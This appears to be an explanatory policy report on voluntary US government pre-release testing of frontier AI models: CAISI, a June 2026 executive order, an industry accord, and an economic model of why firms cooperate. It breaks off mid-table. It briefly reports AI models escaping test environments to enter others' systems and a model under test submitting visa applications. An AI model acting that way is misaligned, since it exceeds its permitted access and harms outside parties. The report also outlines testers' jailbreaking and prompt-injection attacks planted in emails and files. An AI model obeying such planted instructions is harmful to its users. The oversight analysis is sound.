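# Voluntary government testing of frontier AI models: whether it can work without a law, and why rules that rest on executive orders are fragile

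## Frontier models, their government testers and the ways Washington can act

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. As the field advances, a model can lose this status within months. In the United States, a small federal office called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests some of these models before the public can use them. Evaluation by someone outside the company before launch is called pre-release testing. No act of Congress requires it. It rests on agreements between CAISI and five companies, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, and a one-page pledge that six companies signed at the White House that September. Whether this arrangement can work, and for how long, depends a good deal on who does the testing and what kind of commitment or order supports it.

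### What a government tester does

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST's March 2026 slides (NIST, 2026) list what CAISI gets under its memoranda with the companies, including privileged access to models before and after release. The companies also waive their usual terms of service so that testers may "jailbreak" a model (talk it past its safeguards) and probe it for security holes. Developers frequently also supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They do this because, if a model refuses every question about a pathogen, the tester learns little about what an attacker could extract once the safeguards fail.

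Some of the test tasks are automated exams in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. Others, which CAISI coordinates across several agencies, check for hacking, chemistry or biology abilities that an attacker could use. CAISI has not disclosed the tests it will use on unreleased American models, but its published comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with its rivals suggests what they might look like. As DeepLearning.AI reported in *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, CAISI ran nine widely used public benchmarks and its own test, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language.

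CAISI also tests agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. An attacker can plant an instruction in an email or file that the agent may then obey. To study this, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic documents. It also wrote a program that uses a kind of evolution to improve attacks round after round, and measures how much searching it takes to break a given model. The reason, according to NIST's slides, is that ordinary security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model holds up against an attacker who adapts.

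The results go confidentially to the developer, which can use them to repair its safeguards, and to national security agencies. The public sees little of them. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but NIST's running list of the office's work consists largely of guidance documents, assessments of Chinese models and a few joint exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Any such instruction did not end publication on Chinese models, since NIST later posted an item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August.

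### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration founded the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first budget was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's online reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes its testing as an American counterpart to the work of safety institutes in Britain and the European Union. The trade outlet MeriTalk dates the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set out how the institute would receive the company's major new models. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

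The office survived the change of president in January 2025 but was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which removed the word "safety" from its name. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, dates the renaming to June 3, 2025. The Commerce Department described the new center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In the AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House gave the center work that included maintaining national-security tests and studying whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

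On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Action Plan. The new texts allow testing in classified settings, and officials from other agencies may take part.

On September 29, 2026, the president ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By the next day, NIST had retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, the year the page was first published). The testing office was renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its duties still include voluntary agreements with developers and a focus on "demonstrable risks" in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, according to NIST's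 *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The older name, CAISI, appears in the announcements and disputes of 2025 and most of 2026.

CAISI's budget is small for its remit. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put it at $11.0 million, about 0.6% of the $1,847.1 million that Congress enacted for NIST in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, the administration asked to raise CAISI's budget to $28.0 million while cutting NIST's overall budget to $854.0 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had already told a House hearing in January that CAISI could "benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

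CAISI makes up for some of this by borrowing specialists from other agencies through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a task force it chairs. They come from the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health.

Its leadership has been less steady. Chris Fall became director in April 2026, and the Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation to Axios on July 20 (*Scoop*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

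The harshest published criticism of CAISI concerns its influence more than its funding. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes CAISI as a body with the right expertise that others have pushed aside. CAISI played only a peripheral part in the government's decisions to put export controls on two Anthropic models and to delay, then approve, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The June 2026 order is consistent with this criticism, since the director of the NSA decides which models it covers and NIST has a consulting role.

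### Four instruments

Washington has four ways to try to get a model tested, and they differ in how easy they are to ignore and to undo.

A statute is a law that Congress passes with the president's signature or over a veto. It can directly oblige a company to act, set a penalty and stay in force after the government that wrote it has left office. No federal statute yet requires pre-release testing of frontier models. Agencies can sometimes use older laws to influence companies, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 with export controls, the rules that restrict sending technology abroad or giving foreign nationals access to it.

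An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can reach companies only through powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given the president. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used such powers to require developers to notify the government when they trained very large models. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 has no such requirement. Under its closing clauses, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) and standard for executive orders, agencies carry out the order only as far as existing law and available money allow, and no one gains a right to enforce it in court. Funding is a real constraint. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Treasury had not specifically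 requested funds for the cybersecurity clearinghouse that the president told it to set up.

An agency's agreement with a company covers only the two parties that sign. CAISI uses memorandums of understanding with developers, which usually record what each side intends to do and leave both free to withdraw. They are also easy to revise, as CAISI showed when it reworked its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under a new administration. The government has not disclosed the details of the 2026 agreements, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has kept to its side. The Congressional Research Service criticizes the original two agreements for providing no public transparency about testing and for leaving out other frontier developers.

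A company's pledge is weaker still. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed one such pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), on September 29, 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding" (quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026), *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

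| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can cancel it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Anyone it covers, companies included | Congress, by passing another statute; courts can strike it down | The penalties in its text, which agencies and courts enforce |
| Executive order | Federal agencies | The president who signed it or any later one | Correction inside the executive branch; no outsider can sue under the June 2026 order |
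| Agency's agreement | The agency and the company that signed | Usually either side | Normally no more than the end of cooperation |
| Company's pledge | The company, as a matter of reputation | The company | Criticism, and perhaps the government's displeasure |

The Accord and CAISI's testing agreements also don't cover the same set of companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but are not among the five companies whose agreements CAISI announced in 2024 and May 2026. A statute could cover every developer above a set threshold, while coverage under the other instruments depends largely on which companies choose to take part.

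### Why policy turned in 2026

For more than a year, the second Trump administration mostly removed AI rules. It repealed Biden's orders, then issued new orders against state AI laws that it considered burdensome. Its approach changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would limit the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The announcement "set off alarm bells across Silicon Valley and Washington", according to *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, an NPR story published by Michigan Public.

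Officials were worried that the model could do this without human guidance, and against major operating systems and applications. Anthropic had given it to about 50 organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and patch holes in their own software. Participants reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 more organisations, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power to serve both those users and the government. A private firm had chosen who would get a powerful hacking tool, and officials were disputing its choices after the fact, with no settled procedure for doing so.

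CAISI's three new agreements followed within weeks. By then the White House was also considering an order that would require government approval before a model's release, but it did not adopt that version. In late May the president called off the signing of a voluntary version, which would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, over fears that it would slow American companies in their race with China. The June 2 order allowed up to 30 days, and Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference between the two texts. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models.

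Mythos was only one cause of the policy shift. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to testing in 2024, and the Action Plan had told CAISI to maintain national-security evaluations nine months before anyone outside Anthropic was discussing the model's release. Concern about hacking was growing anyway. The security firm CrowdStrike, cited by Davis Wright Tremaine, counted 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries than a year earlier. Mythos made testing urgent for the president's staff, and it probably also narrowed the policy's focus. CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers as well, but the June 2026 order sorts models only by their hacking ability.

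### Chronology, January 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | President Trump rescinds the 2023 order | Congressional Research Service |
| June 3, 2025 | The commerce secretary turns the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI | ARI |
| July 23, 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | NIST |
| March 2026 | The White House bars military use of Claude after Anthropic seeks limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* |
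| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | Michigan Public |
| April 2026 | Chris Fall becomes director of CAISI | Axios |
| May 5, 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| Late May 2026 | President Trump declines to sign a draft order with a 90-day review | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| June 2, 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
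| June 5, 2026 | President Trump issues a memorandum on AI for national security agencies | Congressional Research Service |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department puts export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | Transformer |
| June 26, 2026 | Senator Budd asks about reports of a halt to CAISI's publications | Senator Budd's office |
| July 20, 2026 | The Commerce Department confirms Fall's resignation | Axios |
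| August 1, 2026 | The deadline passes for the classified threshold and the voluntary framework | Congressional Research Service |
| September 29, 2026 | Six companies sign the Accord | Basu |
| September 29, 2026 | President Trump orders agencies to write "super intelligence" for "AI" | White House |
| December 2026 | CAISI, now CAISSI, is taking comments on draft guidance for measuring how far AI extends a user's abilities | NIST |

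## What the 2026 order and the Accord ask of developers

In pre-release testing, an outsider runs the model before the public can. This is easy to confuse with other kinds of oversight covered in the same news stories, so it helps to distinguish them before reading the documents.

With notification, a company tells the government, for instance, that it has begun a very large training run or that one of its models has misbehaved, and officials don't need access to the model. The 2023 order required notices of this kind, and in October 2026 a White House task force told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). An outside audit examines the company more than the model. The auditor checks whether the company's own safeguards work, for example whether its monitoring catches what it should and whether anyone acts on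 the alarms. Because the audit focuses on safeguards, a clean result is a poor guide to how well the company's next model could break into a power company's computer systems.

Post-release evaluation, such as CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro, can use the same tests as pre-release testing. The findings still help buyers and defenders, but by then attackers can get the model too. Under licensing, a company may not legally release a model until the government approves it. A government can test models without licensing them, as the US government does now, and it could in principle license them on paperwork alone.

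The June 2026 order offers developers pre-release testing, while the Accord commits its signatories to outside audits. Neither creates a license.

### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

President Trump assigned the Treasury secretary, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to design the review. They had 60 days, until August 1, to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The relevant part of the order, Section 3 in the Federal Register text, is less than a page long, and much of its meaning depends on small words.

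A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. In a hacking task, a model might have to find a flaw in some software, then write code that exploits it. The order's benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", and its tasks are secret. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own model's results.

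It is less clear who applies the threshold. Just after mentioning the threshold, the text assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Read strictly, the phrase refers to setting the threshold, which leaves open who decides whether a given model meets it. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported that the NSA would set the threshold, while IAPS, a research institute, took the same sentence to mean that the director decides which models count as covered. The director probably does both, since the section names nobody else for either job.

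Before deciding, the director consults the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA, and officials in the Department of War. NIST is not on this list, so its consulting role covers only the design of the benchmark and the framework. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the assessments may build on the evaluations CAISI already runs. The order does not require the NSA to use those evaluations.

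The framework consists of three things developers "would be able to" do. They can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, not the public launch, and the order does not specify how much time must pass between the two. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a company could offer three. The order does not define "access". It could mean an ordinary account, a version with the safeguards removed, or a copy of the model on a government computer, and each would let testers find out different things. The order is more specific about protecting the company. Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property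 and "insider risk", the danger that someone with legitimate access leaks or steals the model.

Trusted partners are meant to give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The order also directs CISA to help smaller operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The government now helps choose the partners, but the order doesn't say what happens if the government and the company disagree about one, as they did over Glasswing.

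Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reads this as reinforcing the administration's commitment to a voluntary regime. TechTarget quoted Victoria Espinel, who heads the trade group Business Software Alliance, praising the "voluntary and phased approach", but described the reaction of frontier developers as muted.

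The disclaimer governs only how agencies interpret Section 3, so an official can't cite that section as the legal basis for a license. It does not bar officials from using other powers, such as export controls, to delay a release. In 2026 the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without any licensing rule.

### One model, day by day

Suppose a company called Northfield wants to cooperate and is finishing a model that is unusually good at hacking. Day 0 is the day Northfield first approaches the government.

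| Day | Step | What the order fixes | Where Northfield may decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Northfield asks whether the model is covered | No date; a company can ask while the model is still in development | It can choose not to ask |
| 0–10 | The government runs the classified benchmark | No time limit; ten days is an assumption | It can withdraw the model |
| 10 | The NSA's director finds that the model is covered | The director's role | It cannot veto the finding, but the finding creates no duty |
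| 10–40 | Officials have access to the model | At most 30 days | It can refuse, or offer less time |
| 10–40 | Northfield and the government choose trusted partners | The purpose of early access, but no criteria | It can reject names, or decline to take part |
| 40 | Trusted partners receive the model | Nothing beyond the order of events | It can skip this stage |
| 60 | The public receives the model | Nothing; the 20-day gap is an assumption | It can launch earlier, even on day 0 |

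The order accounts for only 30 of the 60 days. Its ceiling applies to access to models that are already covered, so the time needed to determine whether a model is covered is extra. The benchmark presumably also requires access, because the government has to run the model to score it. A slow benchmark could therefore delay Northfield longer than the review itself, and the order gives Northfield no way to speed up the benchmark.

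Northfield's first chance to decline matters most. The NSA can't score an unreleased model without access to it, so a company that never asks for a score on day 0 stays outside the process until launch. If Northfield declines on day 10, officials at least know that it has a capable hacking model.

If the model had scored below the threshold, the order's process would have ended on day 10. CAISI could still have tested the model for biological and chemical dangers if it had an agreement with Northfield, but nothing in Section 3 would have prompted it to.

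The schedule includes no consequences for a bad result and no repeat test. If testers find on day 35 that the model can disable a water system, the order neither requires Northfield to fix anything nor gives officials a way to stop the launch. Companies also often keep training and adjusting a model until its release and afterwards, so the model the public gets on day 60 may differ from the one the government scored on day 10. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes this as a general problem for AI oversight, since certifying a system at one moment fails when the system changes between measurements. It adds that benchmarks saturate, meaning that models eventually score too high for the test to distinguish between them. A classified benchmark would therefore need regular replacement, and the order does at least direct agencies to "maintain" it.

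### The framework nobody outside can read

All of this follows from the order's text. The framework that the agencies wrote under it may supply some of the missing details, but the White House has kept it from the public.

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that a meeting with companies would follow the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it. The framework concerns models' hacking abilities. It was announced weeks after AI agents had breached companies' systems, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. By September 10 the framework was still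 unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, large companies had read the secret framework, while open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, were mostly left out. A coalition of groups from the left and the right called for its publication. Northfield's schedule helps explain the complaint about unfairness. A large developer that knows how long the benchmark takes can plan a launch around it, while a small one can't tell whether its model is likely to be covered.

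The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the suit on September 3. The government quickly released 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, learned little more from them than the names of two officials involved. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces several of the pages. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that rules known only to a few powerful actors are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

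The two sides reached an agreement in September, but it did not produce the framework. The Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to Protect Democracy declining to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework apparently remained unpublished into December 2026.

Marcus describes the framework as a way to evaluate which models companies can release. That goes further than the order, which disclaims any such power. But agencies could have written procedures that feel compulsory in practice, and outsiders can't tell whether they did without seeing the document. The secrecy also hurts the administration, which cannot easily prove that the review is as voluntary as it claims.

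### How much of this needs to be secret

The government has good security reasons to classify the tests. If the tasks were public, developers could train their models on them, on purpose or by accident, and the scores would become much less informative. Some tasks may involve software flaws that nobody has patched yet, or methods that the NSA uses itself. A published threshold would show foreign developers roughly what level of skill worries American officials, and a company that wanted to avoid review could tune its model to score just below it.

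These reasons support keeping the tasks secret and, somewhat less firmly, the threshold. They don't apply to the procedure, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing how long the NSA may take to answer a company or how a hospital applies to become a trusted partner.

An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that officials keep the detailed hacking tests classified but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or general capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. Export controls on computer chips already use public measures such as processor speed in this way. A rough screen will miss some small models that hack well and catch some large ones that don't. Those errors seem tolerable if companies use the screen only to know when to contact officials, who still decide using the classified benchmark.

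Tech Policy Press also published a broader comparison with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits. In those fields the government combines, to varying degrees, published criteria, public comment on draft rules and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. The comparison is imperfect because the government can keep a product off the market or force changes to it in those fields, but not under the June order. A company has less need for a way to appeal a review it was free to refuse, but that need grows if refusing would hurt the company in practice.

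The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the order lets the NSA's director both write the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. A badly built test might miss a dangerous model or put a harmless one through a month of review, and because the results are classified, few people would find out. The paper also objects that the order contains no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation qualifies. Partners get an advanced model before their competitors do, which makes the choice commercially valuable as well as sensitive.

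It would address the first problem by bringing in federally funded research and development centers. These are nonprofit or university-run laboratories that work under long-term government contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Pentagon would designate some of them as outside assessors, and agency staff with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government already uses a similar division of labour in FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services. For the second problem, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on an organisation's function, so that a regional power company, for example, could check whether it was eligible.

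The laboratories are a sensible choice in some respects. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. An extra assessor would add time, which the Federation concedes but considers manageable. A more serious objection is that the laboratories depend on money from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of Northfield. They would still be better than no outside check, since a second team that repeats a test can catch technical errors even when both teams have the same funder.

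NIST's independence is also in some doubt. Staff at its testing office were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Published criteria would help because outsiders could check the list of partners against the rules, regardless of who wrote them.

### What the Accord commits companies to

The Accord covers more subjects than the order and asks for something quite different. Its signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. "Super intelligence" in the Accord's title just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, so the commitments apply to today's models.

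*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. The bottom layer is the company's own controls, which monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. These controls should cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into systems or using them in unintended ways. Next, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems they reveal. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls again. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone below it and ensures that the problems are fixed.

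The wording about break-ins follows recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. The June order does little to address this problem, because its benchmark measures how well a model can hack, not whether it would hack without being asked or whether its developer would notice.

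However, none of the four layers gives government testers access to a model. A company could carry out the whole Accord without ever contacting CAISI or the NSA. The third layer comes closest to pre-release testing, because an "evaluator" might well run the model, but the evaluator's task is to judge the company's controls, and the Accord doesn't require that work to happen before a launch. If Northfield had also signed the Accord, its evaluator might have arrived before day 0 or long after day 60.

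The Accord also has no penalty and no enforcer. President Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and Basu summarized the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino describes the auditors as reporting to the board committee and mentions no government agency that would receive their findings. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. They also acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

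### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

The Accord had no dates when the companies signed it. The dates came from a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which the president announced on October 4 after meeting AI executives the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and former White House AI czar David Sacks, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The report is therefore due in the first half of February 2027, depending on which day the count starts.

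The Force took its first "action" before it had formally adopted its charter. That action followed a case in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force adopted its charter around October 15. On reporting incidents, the Force warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Such reporting notifies officials of what went wrong during a company's own tests. It may lead them to ask for more, but it does not let them examine the model.

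On December 3 Clayton and other leaders of the Force met the six companies and agreed on a timetable, which the White House published that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The list names SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI.

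The dates make compliance with the Accord easier to check. In January, anyone can ask whether Meta has hired an auditor, which is easier to answer than whether its controls are adequate. The Accord is still "nonbinding", according to a report by the news site Semafor quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

The order of the deadlines is a little odd, because the auditors are to be in place a month before the minimum standards. An auditor who starts early could help a company write sensible standards, but would then judge its controls against rules the auditor had helped draft. Each company also hires its own auditor, and the timetable includes no common test of who is qualified or independent enough. It doesn't set a date for the auditors to finish or commit the companies to publishing the findings.

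## Why a company might submit to testing without a law

In the day-by-day schedule, the invented company Northfield could decline at almost every step. Whether it would depends on what testing costs, what the company gets in return, and what it expects to happen if it says no. A simple condition ties these together. A company takes part if

c ≤ b + p × m

In this condition, c is the cost of delay and disclosure, and b is the private benefit, such as reputation, government contracts and free expert testing. The chance that refusing leads to a mandate (a law that makes testing compulsory) is p, and m is the extra cost of that mandate to the company, compared with having no rule.

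The condition comes from comparing taking part with refusing. A company that takes part ends up with b − c, while one that refuses loses nothing today but faces an expected loss of p × m. Taking part is at least as good as refusing when b − c ≥ −(p × m), which rearranges into the line above.

As an illustration, suppose that c = 60, b = 20 and m = 200, in millions of dollars. The cost exceeds the benefit by 40, so the expected loss from the threat, pm, has to be at least 40 for Northfield to cooperate. That requires p to be at least 40 ÷ 200, or 0.2. Northfield cooperates if it estimates p at 0.25 but refuses if it estimates p at 0.1.

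The variable p is the amount by which this company's refusal raises the chance that Congress passes a law, not the overall chance of a law. If Northfield expects a law with probability 0.50 after refusing and 0.45 after cooperating, p is only 0.05. A company that expects a law whatever it does therefore has little reason to volunteer, except perhaps for practice.

### The model behind the condition

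The reasoning comes from environmental economics. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli 1998) models agreements between regulators and polluters who might otherwise face legislation. *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson and Wu 2003) describes that model as a regulator bargaining with a single firm over how much pollution the firm will cut. An earlier version, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli 1997), found that when there is only one firm, there is always a deal that benefits both sides. The size of the cut depends on how likely legislation is. If it is likely enough, the agreed cut can be the best one for society, but it may not be.

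Unlike their model, the simple condition treats the government's request as fixed, so the company can only say yes or no. In their model, a weak threat still produces an agreement, but a weak one. This matters for AI testing because the 30 days in the June 2026 order are only a maximum. Suppose each day costs Northfield 2, so 30 days cost the 60 above, and officials count a shorter period as participation. At p = 0.2, Northfield would accept all 30 days. At p = 0.1 it would accept 20, and with no threat it would still accept 10, because the private benefit covers them. A government that counted only participants would record all three cases as the same.

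The condition also takes p as given, but companies can spend money to change it. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003), lobbying determines the probability of legislation. Suppose p starts at 0.3 and a campaign could lower it to 0.1. Testing costs Northfield a net 40, while refusing after the campaign costs an expected 20 plus the cost of the campaign. Lobbying and refusing is therefore cheaper than testing if the campaign costs less than 20.

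### What goes into the cost and the benefit

Delay is probably the larger part of c for most developers. Companies plan AI launches months ahead and coordinate them with product releases and customers' projects, as TechTarget notes, so even a short delay can be expensive. The cost falls if government testers work while the company runs its own checks, since the model would not have been on sale then anyway. Trevor Horwitz of the compliance firm TrustNet told TechTarget that established developers can absorb review periods more easily than small ones. c can therefore differ between companies even when the review takes the same 30 days.

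A government tester can offer expertise that is hard to buy, such as staff who know classified attack methods. Testing can also help a company win customers. Lisa Falzone, who runs a security-screening company, told TechTarget that a federal review could become a "meaningful trust signal" for buyers. Buyers choosing a supplier already weigh two voluntary security schemes that companies were at first free to ignore: SOC 2, an audit of how a vendor protects data, and the government's own FedRAMP. A developer that sells mostly to agencies, banks and hospitals would gain more from such a signal than one that sells chatbots to the public.

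However, a company benefits from the signal just by taking part, whatever the testers find. If the results stay confidential, a customer can't tell a company that passed easily from one that ignored a list of serious problems. Horwitz warned against reading a government review as a guarantee of safety.

### What a promise never to legislate does

If the government publicly promises never to impose a mandate, and companies believe it, p falls to zero and the condition becomes c ≤ b. In the illustrative figures, c is 60 and b is 20, so Northfield refuses the full review. If Northfield only half believes the promise and lowers p from 0.3 to 0.15, it still refuses, because p must be at least 0.2 for it to accept. A promise that any future law will be mild lowers m instead. If m falls from 200 to 100 while p stays at 0.3, the right-hand side comes to 50, which is still less than c.

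The June 2026 order does not go quite this far, since it disclaims only licensing, and a law could require testing without requiring approval. A president also cannot make promises on behalf of a later Congress or president. But the disclaimer, together with President Trump's remark that AI companies should police themselves, lowers p.

A reasonable argument for such a promise is that companies may share more with officials who can't use the information to regulate them. If so, the promise would lower c as well as p. To be worthwhile in the example, though, it would have to lower c from 60 to 20. Trust may reduce some of c, particularly the fear of disclosure, but a promise would not shorten a delay.

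### When a rival does not wait

Now suppose that a rival is about to launch a similar model and won't wait for testers. Each week of delay loses Northfield customers who may not come back, which raises c from 60 to 100. The threat then has to be worth 80, so p must reach 0.4.

If p is 0.3, Northfield waits for testing when its rival does and refuses when its rival refuses. A rival with the same costs would do the same. Two outcomes are then stable, one in which both companies wait and one in which neither does, even though the law, the models and the threat are the same in both. Which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

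A government request can therefore help without compelling anyone. If officials ask every leading developer at once, on the same terms, each has some reason to think that the others will wait too. At p = 0.3, the right-hand side of the condition is 80, which is also Northfield's expected cost when it gives even odds that the rival will wait, so anything better than even odds is enough. Rivals could try to agree on this among themselves, but competitors who coordinate product releases face antitrust problems, and a common request from the government spares them at least the negotiation.

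Reassurance can only bring c back down to 60, so at p = 0.1 Northfield would refuse even if it were certain that everyone else would wait. Reassurance also works poorly on developers, such as foreign companies, that never get the request or have no reason to honour it. And it depends on companies being able to check on each other. Northfield can see when a rival launches, but not whether the rival gave the NSA thirty days beforehand or three, because the framework and the 2026 agreements are secret.

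### The holdout problem

When Congress threatens a whole industry with a law, a company may be tempted to leave the testing to others. If their cooperation is enough to keep Congress from acting, the company can refuse and avoid both the testing and the law. Segerson and Miceli found that such free-riding can make an agreement less likely when there are several firms.

*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) works through an example with two identical firms. Without intervention, each earns 100 and emits 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 to 16 and will tax both firms if they miss the target. If both join the voluntary agreement, each cuts 2 units and earns 96. If only one joins, it has to cut all 4 units itself. The table lists Firm 1's profit first, then Firm 2's.

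| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
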